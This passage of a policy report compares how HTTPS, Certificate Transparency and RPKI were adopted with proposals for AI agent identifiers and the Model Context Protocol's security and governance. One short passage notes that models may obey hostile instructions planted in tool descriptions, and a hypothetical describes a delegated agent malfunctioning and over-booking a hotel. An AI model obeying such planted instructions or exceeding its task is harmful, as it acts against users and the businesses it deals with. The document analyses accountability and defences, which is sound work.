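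Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular and found that the number without encryption fell from 62,142 in September 2015 to 20,362 in January 2019. Let's Encrypt has since grown to serve 762 million websites, according to ISRG's annual report (2025), though ISRG says it "can't claim all the credit" for the spread of encryption.

### Browser warnings

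In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. In July 2018, Chrome started labelling every HTTP page "Not secure". Since October 2026, it has by default required permission from all users before opening a public site without HTTPS (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

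DeBlasio and colleagues, who work on Chrome, concede that the label was a weak measure because people overlook it and it appears only after the browser has made the unsafe connection. But they say a stronger warning would have ruined browsing for users while so much of the web was unencrypted. By 2025 a stronger warning was practical. When Google tried the permission request on a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one a week. Carrying out a gatekeeper's threat therefore disrupts users less as adoption rises, and browser makers could hardly have used the threat to get adoption started.

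The encrypted share barely moved between 2020 and 2025, although the label was there throughout. According to Thompson and colleagues, the largest part of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Many home networks use the same address, so it has no single owner for an authority to verify. Google also contacted the companies behind the most unencrypted visits. For many of them, switching to HTTPS wasn't especially hard, but nobody had given it any attention.

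### The US order on federal websites

In June 2015 the White House ordered all public federal websites to use HTTPS by the end of 2016. The order also required HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to make only encrypted connections to a site. 18F (2017), a government technology team that worked on the change, tracked about 1,000 executive-branch .gov domains. The share with HSTS rose from 2 to 43 per cent by the deadline, and much of the late increase came in December.

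More than half of the domains still lacked the setting at the deadline. But agencies had more than the deadline to respond to, because officials also published compliance data and sent reports directly to each agency's security chief. 18F recalls many technical questions from agencies that wanted to improve their results.

### How far the evidence separates the three

| What is counted | Before | After | Source |
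|---|---|---|---|
| Page visits in Chrome, over HTTPS | 30–45%, 2015 | 95–99%, around 2020 | Thompson and colleagues |
| 100 leading sites, HTTPS by default | 24%, February 2016 | 44%, February 2017 | Felt and colleagues |
| About a million sites, HTTPS by default | 5%, April 2016 | 10%, February 2017 | Felt and colleagues |
| 141,000 long-standing popular sites, no encryption | 44%, September 2015 | 14%, January 2019 | Aas and colleagues |
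| US federal domains, HSTS on | 2%, June 2015 | 43%, December 2016 | 18F |
| About a million sites, HSTS on | 1%, April 2016 | 3%, February 2017 | Felt and colleagues |

Bucknall and colleagues credit free certificates, browser warnings and the federal order with making HTTPS widespread. The evidence is best for the order, because the rest of the web provides a rough comparison group. HSTS hardly spread among other sites in those years, and 18F reasonably concludes that federal agencies would not have moved so far without the policy, though it was judging its own work. But the order covered a tiny part of the web and can't have had much direct effect on the worldwide figures.

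Let's Encrypt clearly did a great deal for small sites and much less for total traffic. In March 2017, when most desktop browsing was already encrypted, its certificates secured 0.44 per cent of the encrypted connections made by people testing the next version of Firefox. By September 2019 the figure was 3.7 per cent. Even among the 141,000 sites that Aas and colleagues followed, Let's Encrypt didn't account for all the growth in encryption. The number of encrypted sites rose by about 41,800, but Let's Encrypt covered only 30,200 of all the encrypted sites in the group in 2019, so other authorities accounted for at least 11,500 of the increase. The number is probably much higher, since three-quarters of the long-standing popular sites that use Let's Encrypt had previously used another authority.

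Felt and colleagues explain HTTPS adoption differently for small and large sites. They credit Let's Encrypt and hosting platforms such as Squarespace for the growth among small sites. They think large sites responded to public demand and wanted new browser features that worked only over HTTPS. Withholding features is another way for browsers to use their power as gatekeepers, and it may have led the largest sites to adopt HTTPS before any warning did.

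The effect of the warnings is the hardest to isolate. Chrome's users all got them at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. The share of leading sites using HTTPS by default had nearly doubled in the year before February 2017, when the password warnings were only just appearing, although some site owners may have acted on advance notice. The warnings could explain part of the rise from 2017 to 2020, but so could the continued growth of Let's Encrypt or Google's decision to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results.

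### DigiNotar and the case for a public register

Encryption does not help if the certificate is false. Any authority on a browser's list can issue a certificate for any domain, so the weakest authority sets the level of security for everyone.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for google.com. Someone used that certificate to intercept the connections of people at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The public found out at the end of August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a record of Google's genuine keys. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

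For most sites, nobody would have noticed a wrongly issued certificate, because a domain's owner had no way to find out that an authority had issued one in the domain's name. Engineers at Google proposed to fix this with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of certificates, and the IETF published a specification in 2013. *Mission Accomplished?* (Amann, Gasser and colleagues, 2017) describes the purpose of Certificate Transparency as making the system of authorities auditable.

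Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt promising to publish the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours. The authority puts the receipts inside the finished certificate, and the browser checks them when someone visits the site. Domain owners, or services working for them, watch the logs for certificates the owners did not request. Certificate Transparency makes it very difficult to use a false certificate secretly, although it can't stop an authority from issuing one.

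Thefts like the one at DigiNotar remain possible. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) links to an account of a security researcher's report that private keys belonging to eight subordinate authorities of the company eMudhra had been compromised. A thief with such a key can sign a certificate for any site. But Chrome will reject the certificate without receipts, which the thief can get only by submitting it to a public log.

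### Thirty hashes for a billion certificates

The logs would be of little use if their operators could remove entries unnoticed. The design prevents this with hashes, which are short fingerprints of data (32 bytes here). Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

The log hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until a single root hash remains, which it signs. Suppose a log has eight entries and someone wants proof that it contains entry 3. The log supplies three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one for entries 1 and 2 together, and the one for entries 5 to 8. The person checking then works upwards:

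1. Hash entry 3 and combine the result with the hash for entry 4, which gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. Combine that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. Combine that with the hash for entries 5 to 8, which gives the root.
4. Compare this root with the one the log signed. They match only if entry 3 is in the log.

Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. Since 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824, thirty hashes are enough for a billion certificates. Those hashes take up 960 bytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full list of a billion hashes.

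A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. This makes the log append-only, meaning the operator can add entries but can't delete or alter one without detection. An operator could still try to show different versions to different people, so outside monitors need to compare the signed roots they receive. In ordinary browsing, the browser only checks the signatures on the receipts.

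### Why authorities complied

Chrome began requiring receipts in 2015 for the most expensive class of certificates, and then for every certificate issued after April 30, 2018. If an authority had refused to comply, its certificates would not have worked in Chrome, the world's most popular browser. Apple introduced a similar rule in October 2018, and Firefox followed in 2025.

The rule applied only to new certificates, so old ones could expire normally and there was no single date by which everyone had to switch. It also put the work on the certificate authorities, a fairly small group of organisations that cannot do business without the browser makers' approval, and required nothing of website owners.

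HPKP, a rival remedy from the same period, shows how much this mattered. It let a site tell browsers to accept only certain keys for its domain, which would have blocked a false certificate from an authority like DigiNotar. But each site owner had to set it up and accept the risks. Aas and colleagues point out that a site that lost its keys could go offline, and that an attacker who briefly took over a domain could lock out its owner. Felt and colleagues found HPKP on 0.5 per cent of about a million sites in early 2017, and Chrome later dropped it.

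### RPKI and the absence of a gatekeeper in routing

The networks that make up the internet use a protocol called BGP to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. BGP has no way to verify these announcements, so a network can announce someone else's addresses, maliciously or by mistake, and receive traffic meant for them. RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record.

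The IETF published the basic design of RPKI in 2012, and Bucknall and colleagues report that it has only recently reached 50 per cent coverage. That figure most likely counts routes with a signed record, and a record gives no protection on networks that don't check it.

No single company can cut off every network that hasn't adopted RPKI, because routing depends on tens of thousands of independent networks. Goldberg and Liu (2013), in *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, study what a government might do instead. In their model, a network upgrades once doing so would connect it to a large enough group of other adopters, and the government looks for the smallest set of networks it can recruit to make the rest follow. They admit that the government would struggle to learn how large a group each network requires, since networks keep this private and many are in countries that might not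 cooperate. RPKI should spread more easily than the upgrades in their model, because it can block some false routes without an unbroken chain of adopters.

### The power of a few browser makers

A website can change its hosting company or certificate authority, but it can't choose its visitors' browsers. Nobody had comparable leverage to make domain owners adopt DNSSEC. A resolver operator that refused unsigned names would cut its customers off from about 95 per cent of domains, and they could switch to another resolver. Browser makers could have applied pressure, but with HTTPS in place they had little reason to.

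The same power lets a few companies set terms for the whole web. On December 3, 2026, Google announced that from March 15, 2027 Chrome will stop accepting authorities that use one common type of key, as part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Affected sites have a little over three months to get a new certificate, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning. There may be good security reasons for the short deadline, but a law with similar reach would normally involve public debate and some right of appeal.

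A worldwide policy also affects countries unevenly. In February 2017, Chrome on Windows loaded 63 per cent of pages over an encrypted connection in the United States and 29 per cent in South Korea. A warning on every unencrypted page would have interrupted South Koreans nearly twice as often as Americans. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that such differences make global browser policies difficult.

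Websites also came to need a certificate almost as a condition of being online, so the laws that bind certificate authorities now affect more of the web. Let's Encrypt is American, so it refuses anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list and restricts the service it gives some governments. Some people have wanted certificate authorities to police what websites publish, since many phishing sites now have valid certificates. For a time Let's Encrypt checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites. It stopped because an authority can only deny a certificate to a whole domain, so a news site could lose its certificate over one malicious advertisement.

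Google makes Chrome, runs a certificate authority, and operates some of the logs. Until 2022, Chrome required at least one receipt from a Google log, so every other authority depended on a competitor's service to sell certificates that Chrome would accept.

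## Identifiers for AI agents

A certificate lets a visitor confirm which website they have reached, but a website has no equally reliable way to identify a visiting AI agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers, so that anyone dealing with an agent could look up what it is and whom to contact if it causes harm. Two and a half years later, companies can buy software that gives their own agents credentials and limits what they can access, but people harmed by someone else's agent have gained much less.

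### One identifier per session

The identifiers that agents already use mostly refer to a customer. An API key, the code a program sends to access a service, works with only one service and doesn't distinguish between two agents that share it. An agent can also state its name in a request, but an attacker can copy the name.

Chan and colleagues wanted to identify each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's continuous session with it. The same model can behave very differently in two sessions, because the users gave different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of the sessions. They compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which refers to one particular plane and lets people look up its maintenance and incident history.

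An ID in their scheme has two parts. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are any other information that might help someone decide how to treat the agent. They suggest that deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users, begin with three attributes:

- a system card, in which the developer describes the system and its test results;
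- a database of past incidents involving the system;
- the IDs of any agents that created this one, and of any that it has created.

The third attribute is included because an agent can hand parts of a task to other agents. If someone sets up an agent to run phone scams and it creates a hundred more to make the calls, an investigator with one caller's ID could trace it to the original agent. An ID could also include the user's name, but Chan and colleagues think this may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when an agent works with critical infrastructure.

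Deployers would need rules for when a new instance begins. Under the suggested rules, a new chat gets a new ID, while a reopened conversation keeps its old one because its history still matters. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID and a link to their common origin. Users could easily get around these rules, for example by pasting an old conversation into a new chat, which would get a new ID with no link to the old one.

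The service, the user and any other agent involved would receive the ID during the interaction. Auditors and regulators could get it later from records. A deployer could hide some attributes from some of these parties. For example, it could let only a government authority see who the user is.

### Three ways to fake an ID

An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the service, invent one and attribute it to a reputable deployer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing technology can deal with all three. TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, prevents changes in transit. A deployer's digital signature exposes an invented ID. To prevent the third attack, the deployer can cryptographically tie the ID to what the agent sends, much as the C2PA standard ties a record of origin to a photograph.

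These measures show who issued an ID and which agent it belongs to, but the information in it may still be wrong. OpenAI, for example, had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating its system card. Chan and colleagues leave open how a service should decide which deployers to trust.

### Who was supposed to want them

Users gain little from identifying the agents they run, so the proposal depended on pressure from others. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large transfer. Online services could limit how many requests they accept from agents without one. Large companies could avoid unidentified agents, and software could warn people about them, as browsers warn about unencrypted sites.

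Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and said services should still admit agents without them. That was sensible, because a service that refused unidentified agents in 2024 would have refused practically all of them. Browser makers likewise waited until most of the web was encrypted before using their strongest warnings against unencrypted sites. But admitting agents without IDs also meant that nobody had to adopt them.

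### What the 2025 paper added

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes IDs in a larger set of shared systems for managing agents. Two of the other systems would supply information for the IDs to carry.

Identity binding means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking them to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

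The second is certification. An auditor, for example, could vouch for which tools an agent can use, how it handles sensitive data or how closely people supervise it. The 2025 paper also cites TrustARC as a reason for caution. The company certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking, and a 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites it had not certified.

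Chan and Wei's group also recognised a practical problem with requiring IDs. Many services deal with both agents and ordinary programs, which have no ID to show. A separate entrance for agents would help, and services could attract agents to it with faster access. But the group warns that services may have little time to set one up, because agents that learn to use pages made for people will need it less.

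It leaves several basic questions open:

- Where should services require IDs, and what should an ID contain?
- When should an ID lead to a named user, and who may ask an intermediary for the name?
- Should there be a registry of certain agents, or a system for reviewing them?
- May someone who has an agent's identifier contact the agent?

The paper also acknowledges that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas tools that let a user review or undo an agent's actions help even if hardly anyone else has them. IDs therefore have the same network effect that held back DNSSEC.

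### A hotel booking that goes wrong

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel room. The agent creates a second agent to deal with the hotel, and the second agent malfunctions and reserves forty rooms. If everything in the two papers existed, events might go like this:

1. The second agent sends a signed ID with its first request. The hotel checks the signature, sees which company runs the agent and which agent created it, and stores the ID with the booking.
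2. When the extra reservations arrive, the hotel blocks the ID and reports it to the deployer.
3. The deployer finds reports from other hotels about the same ID. It follows the link to the first agent, shuts down both and tells the traveller.
4. The hotel asks the intermediary who the traveller is, so that it can claim its losses.
5. The deployer adds the incident to the agent's record, where other services can see it.

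Without IDs, the hotel can still cancel the agent's API key or block its internet address. Either step may protect the hotel, but the agent can move on to another hotel. The hotel may also have a name and card number from the booking, which give it some recourse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about their example of scam calls, where IDs would save investigators time but wouldn't necessarily let them do anything they couldn't do before.

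The incident record would be the newest element for the hotel, and it depends most on wide adoption. Suppose an agent has caused trouble at three services, and each had a probability *p* of reporting it. The chance that the next service finds at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which is 27 per cent if one service in ten reports and 88 per cent if half do. The calculation assumes that the agent still has the same ID, but a user can give it a new one by starting a new session.

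### Credentials inside companies

Most of what companies have built since 2024 controls access. A typical product lists a company's agents, gives each one a credential, and limits the data and tools it can use. Shaping Tomorrow's *Identity Before Capability* (2026) predicts that a register of agents and a switch to shut them down will become standard in the systems companies use to manage logins and access. In September 2026 Nvidia introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform, which controls agents' identity and authority while they run and can add monitoring in hardware (Jadhav, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, 2026).

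Many of these products use two standards that predate the 2024 proposal. SPIFFE gives a running program a short-lived certificate so other programs can verify its identity. OAuth lets a person grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, also uses OAuth.

Uptake is still low. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, and the rest let agents use people's credentials. The figures date from April 2026 at the latest, before some of the newer products had time to spread. They also cover only how organisations manage their own agents, so they don't show how many agents an outsider could identify.

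*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords. The agent can then impersonate the user, and a website may be unable to tell which of them did something, which is the problem that IDs are meant to solve.

### Signed requests and card payments

Some schemes extend beyond a single company. In 2025 Cloudflare, which protects many websites, proposed Web Bot Auth. A company that runs an agent signs the agent's requests, so a website can confirm where they came from. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests the same year. Signing requests addresses Chan and colleagues' concern about forged names, but the signature identifies only the company that runs the agent, not the particular session.

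Card networks have gone further because they already know who pays. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, uses signed requests to show a shop that Visa has approved an agent and that the agent is there to buy something. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them a substitute for the customer's card number. If a purchase goes wrong, the bank can identify the cardholder and the existing rules for disputes apply. These schemes would not help the owner of a forum that an agent floods with spam, because the agent never uses a card.

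Nobody seems to have published how many websites check agents' signatures, or what share of purchases goes through either card scheme.

### NIST's work in 2026

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes demonstrating how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents, and eventually writing a practical guide.

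The paper treats accountability as a serious problem, including how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and how to connect an agent's action to the person who authorised it. But it covers agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control over them, and leaves "external agents from untrusted sources" out of the first phase. A later phase could include agents that deal with the public, and the hotel in the example would have to wait for it.

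The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Two industry coalitions asked for durable logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that people and agents expect finer control than identity systems can currently provide.

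NIST's August post drew on these comments. It says existing standards can handle many uses inside companies, but that consumers' agents are harder because a business has little control over how they identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is considering credentials that would tie an agent to its user, and NIST describes that work as in its early phases. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on October 27. NIST has gone from a concept to design principles in nine months, which is quick for a standards agency, but design principles come well before a specification that others can build from.

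The US government has the same difficulty with its own AI agents. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing and controlling an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Cossa's office had paid for a shared identity service and planned to begin trials that autumn. Individual agencies may well have their own systems, but if agencies of one government have yet to agree on a common system, unrelated companies will probably find it harder to do so.

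### What was proposed and what exists

| Proposed function | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell one agent from another | Available inside companies; outsiders can usually identify only the company behind an agent, if that |
| Limit or block an agent | Available, but each company or service does it separately |
| Prevent forged IDs | Available for short-lived credentials and signed requests |
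| Trace an agent to the one that created it | Works for a single handover; no standard for longer chains |
| Find the responsible person | Possible inside a company or through a card payment; no general method for outsiders |
| Certify an agent's behaviour | Card networks approve agents for shopping; no common scheme for safety |
| See an agent's past incidents | No shared record |
| Look up any agent publicly | No general registry; companies keep private ones |

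Access control is the part that has been built, most likely because it directly benefits the companies that use it. A company that stops its own agent from deleting a database benefits at once, whatever other companies do. An incident record or a public registry mainly helps people outside the company, while the company that supplies the information bears the cost and some legal risk. The law has not provided the missing incentive. Otsuka and colleagues found no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents and no federal law on AI identity in the United States.

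There is little reason to credit the 2024 proposal with the access controls. Vendors were extending existing products to a new kind of user and would probably have done so without it. It is also too early to call the rest of the proposal a failure by the standard of RFC 5218.

Some of the missing functions could grow out of the existing ones. A company that gives each agent its own credential can record what each one did and for whom, and could hand those records to an investigator. OAuth works well when a person authorises one agent, but it has no complete way to track that permission through a second and third agent, possibly at different companies. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidance documents and judged only one ready for production use, SPIFFE together with related work at the IETF. It confirms which program is running but does not cover what the program may do.

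Otsuka and colleagues doubt that more engineering alone will be enough. The same agent can respond differently to the same input, and anyone with a copy of a model can run it many times, so a credential is weak evidence of what an agent will do next. This is a serious problem for certificates of good behaviour. It matters less for finding the person responsible, just as a car's number plate is useful even though it doesn't predict how the driver will behave.

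### Privacy, surveillance and small developers

Chan and colleagues themselves raise most of the objections to agent IDs. Even an ID that doesn't contain a user's name can expose the user, because the times and details of the agent's activities may be enough to identify them. The deployer may also keep a database that links IDs to accounts, and hackers could steal it or a government could demand it. Once IDs exist, services may press for them to include more and more information.

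Their main reply is to limit where IDs apply and who can read them. The 2025 paper adds the intermediary, which would keep names from ordinary businesses but would also be an obvious target for hackers and governments. The paper leaves open who may ask the intermediary for a name. It also accepts that linking agents to people would be wrong for some uses, because anonymity protects whistleblowers and others at risk.

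IDs could also enable surveillance. Services could compare the IDs they have seen, as advertisers do with cookies, to infer what an agent's owner wants. Advertisers, political campaigns or governments could then try to influence the agent directly. An ID that lasts for one session limits this tracking but weakens accountability, because incident records are less useful without a lasting ID. In its concept paper, NIST asks whether identity information should last for a single task or be permanent.

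IDs could also lead to unfair treatment. A service might refuse agents whose users resemble people who have committed fraud, even though many of those users have done nothing wrong. The owner of a stolen ID could face accusations and lack the expertise to show that the system failed. Chan and colleagues say an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation or be treated as conclusive.

The objection on behalf of small developers is that people who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID. If services start to require one, these people must switch to a large company's agent or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt. This would solve the problem of cost, but Let's Encrypt only has to check whether an applicant controls a domain. Nobody has an equally simple test of whether a home-built agent is safe, or even whether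 it is what its owner says it is. A free ID could show that an agent holds the same key as one that visited last week. This is enough for an agent to build a reputation over time, but a new agent would start without one.

Chan and colleagues' other safeguard is to let agents without IDs keep using services, perhaps at a slower rate. This protects small developers only as long as services choose to allow it. Chan and colleagues also expect that agents with IDs may come to deal mostly with each other, and then people who object to the system may have to join it anyway.

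## The Model Context Protocol for AI agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that lets AI agents use outside tools such as databases, email accounts and web browsers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Anthropic's main competitors adopted it within a year or so, while agent IDs still have no common specification. Many safeguards for agents will have to work with MCP, though it isn't a safeguard itself. Its developers added most of its security after launch.

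### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for each pair of application and tool. Ten applications and a hundred tools could require 1,000 connectors. MCP provides a common format, so each application and each tool needs only one implementation, 110 in total.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. It can run on the user's own computer or somewhere on the internet. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation uses a weather service as its example:

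1. The application requests a list of tools from each server it is connected to. The server returns each tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and the inputs it accepts.
2. The application combines the lists and gives them to the AI model.
3. When the user wants to know the weather in San Francisco, the model picks the tool "weather_current" and fills in the location.
4. The application sends the call to the right server, which runs the tool and returns the result.
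5. The application passes the result to the model, which uses it in its answer.

The model reads each tool's description as it works, so nobody has to program it for a particular tool. A server can also pause a call to request the user's confirmation, for example before deleting data. Requests normally include the application's name and version, but only for debugging and compatibility. This information doesn't prove identity the way agent IDs would.

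### Why it spread

Each new tool made MCP more useful to people building applications, and each new application gave toolmakers more users. DNSSEC has a similar network effect, but MCP's first users didn't have to wait for others to adopt it. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced a specification, free development kits, support in the Claude desktop application and ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, all on the same day. A developer could connect Claude to a company database and benefit immediately.

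AI also reduced the work of writing servers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. The method detects only labelled assistance, so the true shares are probably higher. Designers of earlier internet protocols had no comparable way to reduce the work of adoption.

In March 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic's best-funded rival among start-ups, adopted MCP instead of promoting a format of its own. It added MCP to its kit for building agents, with support in ChatGPT's desktop application to follow, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). By December, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also supported it. That month Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source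 projects. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) names Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the founding contributors.

The number of servers depends heavily on how they are counted. Bucknall and colleagues cite Stein's figure of over 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, but these were unchecked search results. Stein then removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that weren't working servers or didn't list their tools, which left about a quarter. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted only servers that responded over the internet. The download figures in the project's own announcements (Model Context Protocol, 2025, 2026) are for development kits.

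| Count | Date | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 servers | December 2025 | "Published" servers, which the project's own post calls "active" | Agentic AI Foundation |
| 73,338 potential servers | February 2026 | Search results from GitHub and Smithery, a directory of servers, before checks | Stein |
| 19,388 servers | February 2026 | Public servers that passed the checks | Stein |
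| 177,436 tools | February 2026 | Tools on those 19,388 servers | Stein |
| 7,973 servers | 2026 | Live servers on the internet, excluding those on users' own computers | Zhou and colleagues |
| 97 million downloads a month | December 2025 | Development kits, including repeat downloads | Model Context Protocol |
| Nearly 500 million downloads a month | July 2026 | The project's main development kits, including repeat downloads | Model Context Protocol |

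These figures show rapid growth but not the rate of uptake, because none of them is a share of intended users. Bucknall and colleagues note that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since it uses the unchecked figure and a server may be a small program written in an afternoon.

Use is also concentrated in software development, which accounts for 90 per cent of the server downloads that Stein could track, and many of those may come from developers trying things out. But tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads in sixteen months. Stein tracked payment tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Public listings of MCP tools thus gave regulators some early information about what agents can do, without requiring companies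 to adopt a reporting scheme.

### The precedent of TCP/IP and OSI

MCP had working code and users before it had a standards body. The internet's protocols, TCP/IP, beat a rival called OSI in much the same way. Bucknall and colleagues write that OSI had more institutional support in the 1980s. The International Organization for Standardization and an international telecommunications committee developed it, and the European Community, national telephone administrations and companies such as IBM endorsed it.

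The IETF expected proposals to come with working implementations, and engineers revised the proposals as they gained experience. OSI's delegates tried to agree on complete specifications first. They had to accommodate so many interests that the specifications became very complex, and companies struggled to build compatible products from them. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. The World Wide Web then brought TCP/IP so many users that replacing it became practically impossible, and American and European mandates for OSI faded. A few parts of OSI survived, including the certificate format that HTTPS uses.

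Bucknall and colleagues conclude that governments that rely on formal standards processes for AI agents risk losing to faster industry efforts. The history of TCP/IP supports this, though TCP/IP also had public funding and many university users. That history is equally good evidence of a security risk, because TCP/IP spread without any way to verify where a message came from.

### Authorisation after launch

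MCP's first version did not require authorisation for servers on the internet. Its designers had in mind a single application connecting to a program on the same computer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Developers soon put servers online, where a stranger might try to use them to reach someone's email or company records. Thaler and Aboba warned of this danger in protocols that succeed "wildly".

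In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification added optional authorisation based on OAuth (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under OAuth, a service displays a consent screen with the application's name and sends the approval to an address that belongs to the application. Developers normally register that name and address with each service in advance. This doesn't work well for MCP, because users can connect any application to any server and developers can't know which services to register with. The specification therefore relied on dynamic client registration, in which the application registers itself when it first connects.

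A service that accepts registrations from anyone has little reason to trust the names it receives. Model Context Protocol maintainers gave the example of a malicious program that claims to be Claude's desktop application so that the user approves it by mistake. Self-registration also creates a new record for each copy of an application, so a service could end up with thousands of records for the same product. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement self-registration safely.

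Zhou and colleagues found flaws in dynamic registration on 115 of the 119 servers they tested, or 96.6 per cent. Of the 7,973 live MCP servers, 2,428 used OAuth, 1,118 of those advertised dynamic registration, and the team could test 119 of these from start to finish, so the 96.6 per cent is not a rate for all MCP servers. The team had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, and those may well be better protected. The study is strong evidence that developers find dynamic registration hard to get right, but little evidence about servers that use another method.

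Its figure for servers with no protection covers a much larger group of 7,973, of which about 41 per cent let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers the team sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

In November 2025 the maintainers began to prefer a different method, in which an application identifies itself with a web address that its developer controls. The service fetches a file from that address listing the application's name and the places where it may receive approvals. An impostor can't easily put a false file on someone else's website, although a program on a user's computer can still be hard to authenticate. The maintainers kept dynamic registration for compatibility, but in July 2026 they formally deprecated it, which means new software shouldn't use it. They also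 said a future version would remove it. The current specification still lists it as a fallback for services that don't support the new method.

### Whether MCP has a security deficit

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP could repeat the history of the internet, where security was added late and was expensive. A security improvement that everyone has to adopt together would face the same obstacle as DNSSEC, and every new server adds to the work. If developers neglect security while MCP is still growing, they build up a "security deficit" that becomes more expensive to fix.

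In April 2026, the company OX Security reported a weakness in how applications start servers on a user's computer. One proposed remedy was to let applications start only verified servers. This would have stopped every existing local server from launching until its developer published a new description of it. Anthropic replied that the behaviour wasn't a vulnerability in the Model Context Protocol and that application developers were responsible for the safeguards.

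But the paper says it does not "empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP". It argues only that the conditions for one are present, and calls for studies to test whether one exists. The results from Zhou and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because flaws are common in young software and many server owners could fix theirs without waiting for anyone else. To demonstrate a deficit, researchers would have to show that known remedies go unused because too many parties would need to change.

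The July 2026 release is some evidence that MCP can still change. It removed the opening exchange and the sessions that every earlier connection depended on, which broke existing code. The maintainers released updated kits in four programming languages the same day and gave users of several older features at least twelve months to move off them. But developers had asked for the main change because it made large services easier to run. A security measure that costs them money without such a benefit would be a harder test.

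Some weaknesses also lie outside the protocol. An AI model may follow hostile instructions that it finds in a tool's description, and no revision of MCP can fully prevent this. Better models might resist such instructions, so part of the problem could become easier to solve with time.

### Who controls the protocol

Bucknall and colleagues' other concern is that a few companies control MCP. They compare its governance with the IETF's:

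| | IETF | MCP and its foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone; there is no membership | Anyone can contribute to MCP; foundation members pay fees |
| Who makes technical decisions | Working groups, by rough consensus | Six core maintainers, under two lead maintainers with ultimate authority |
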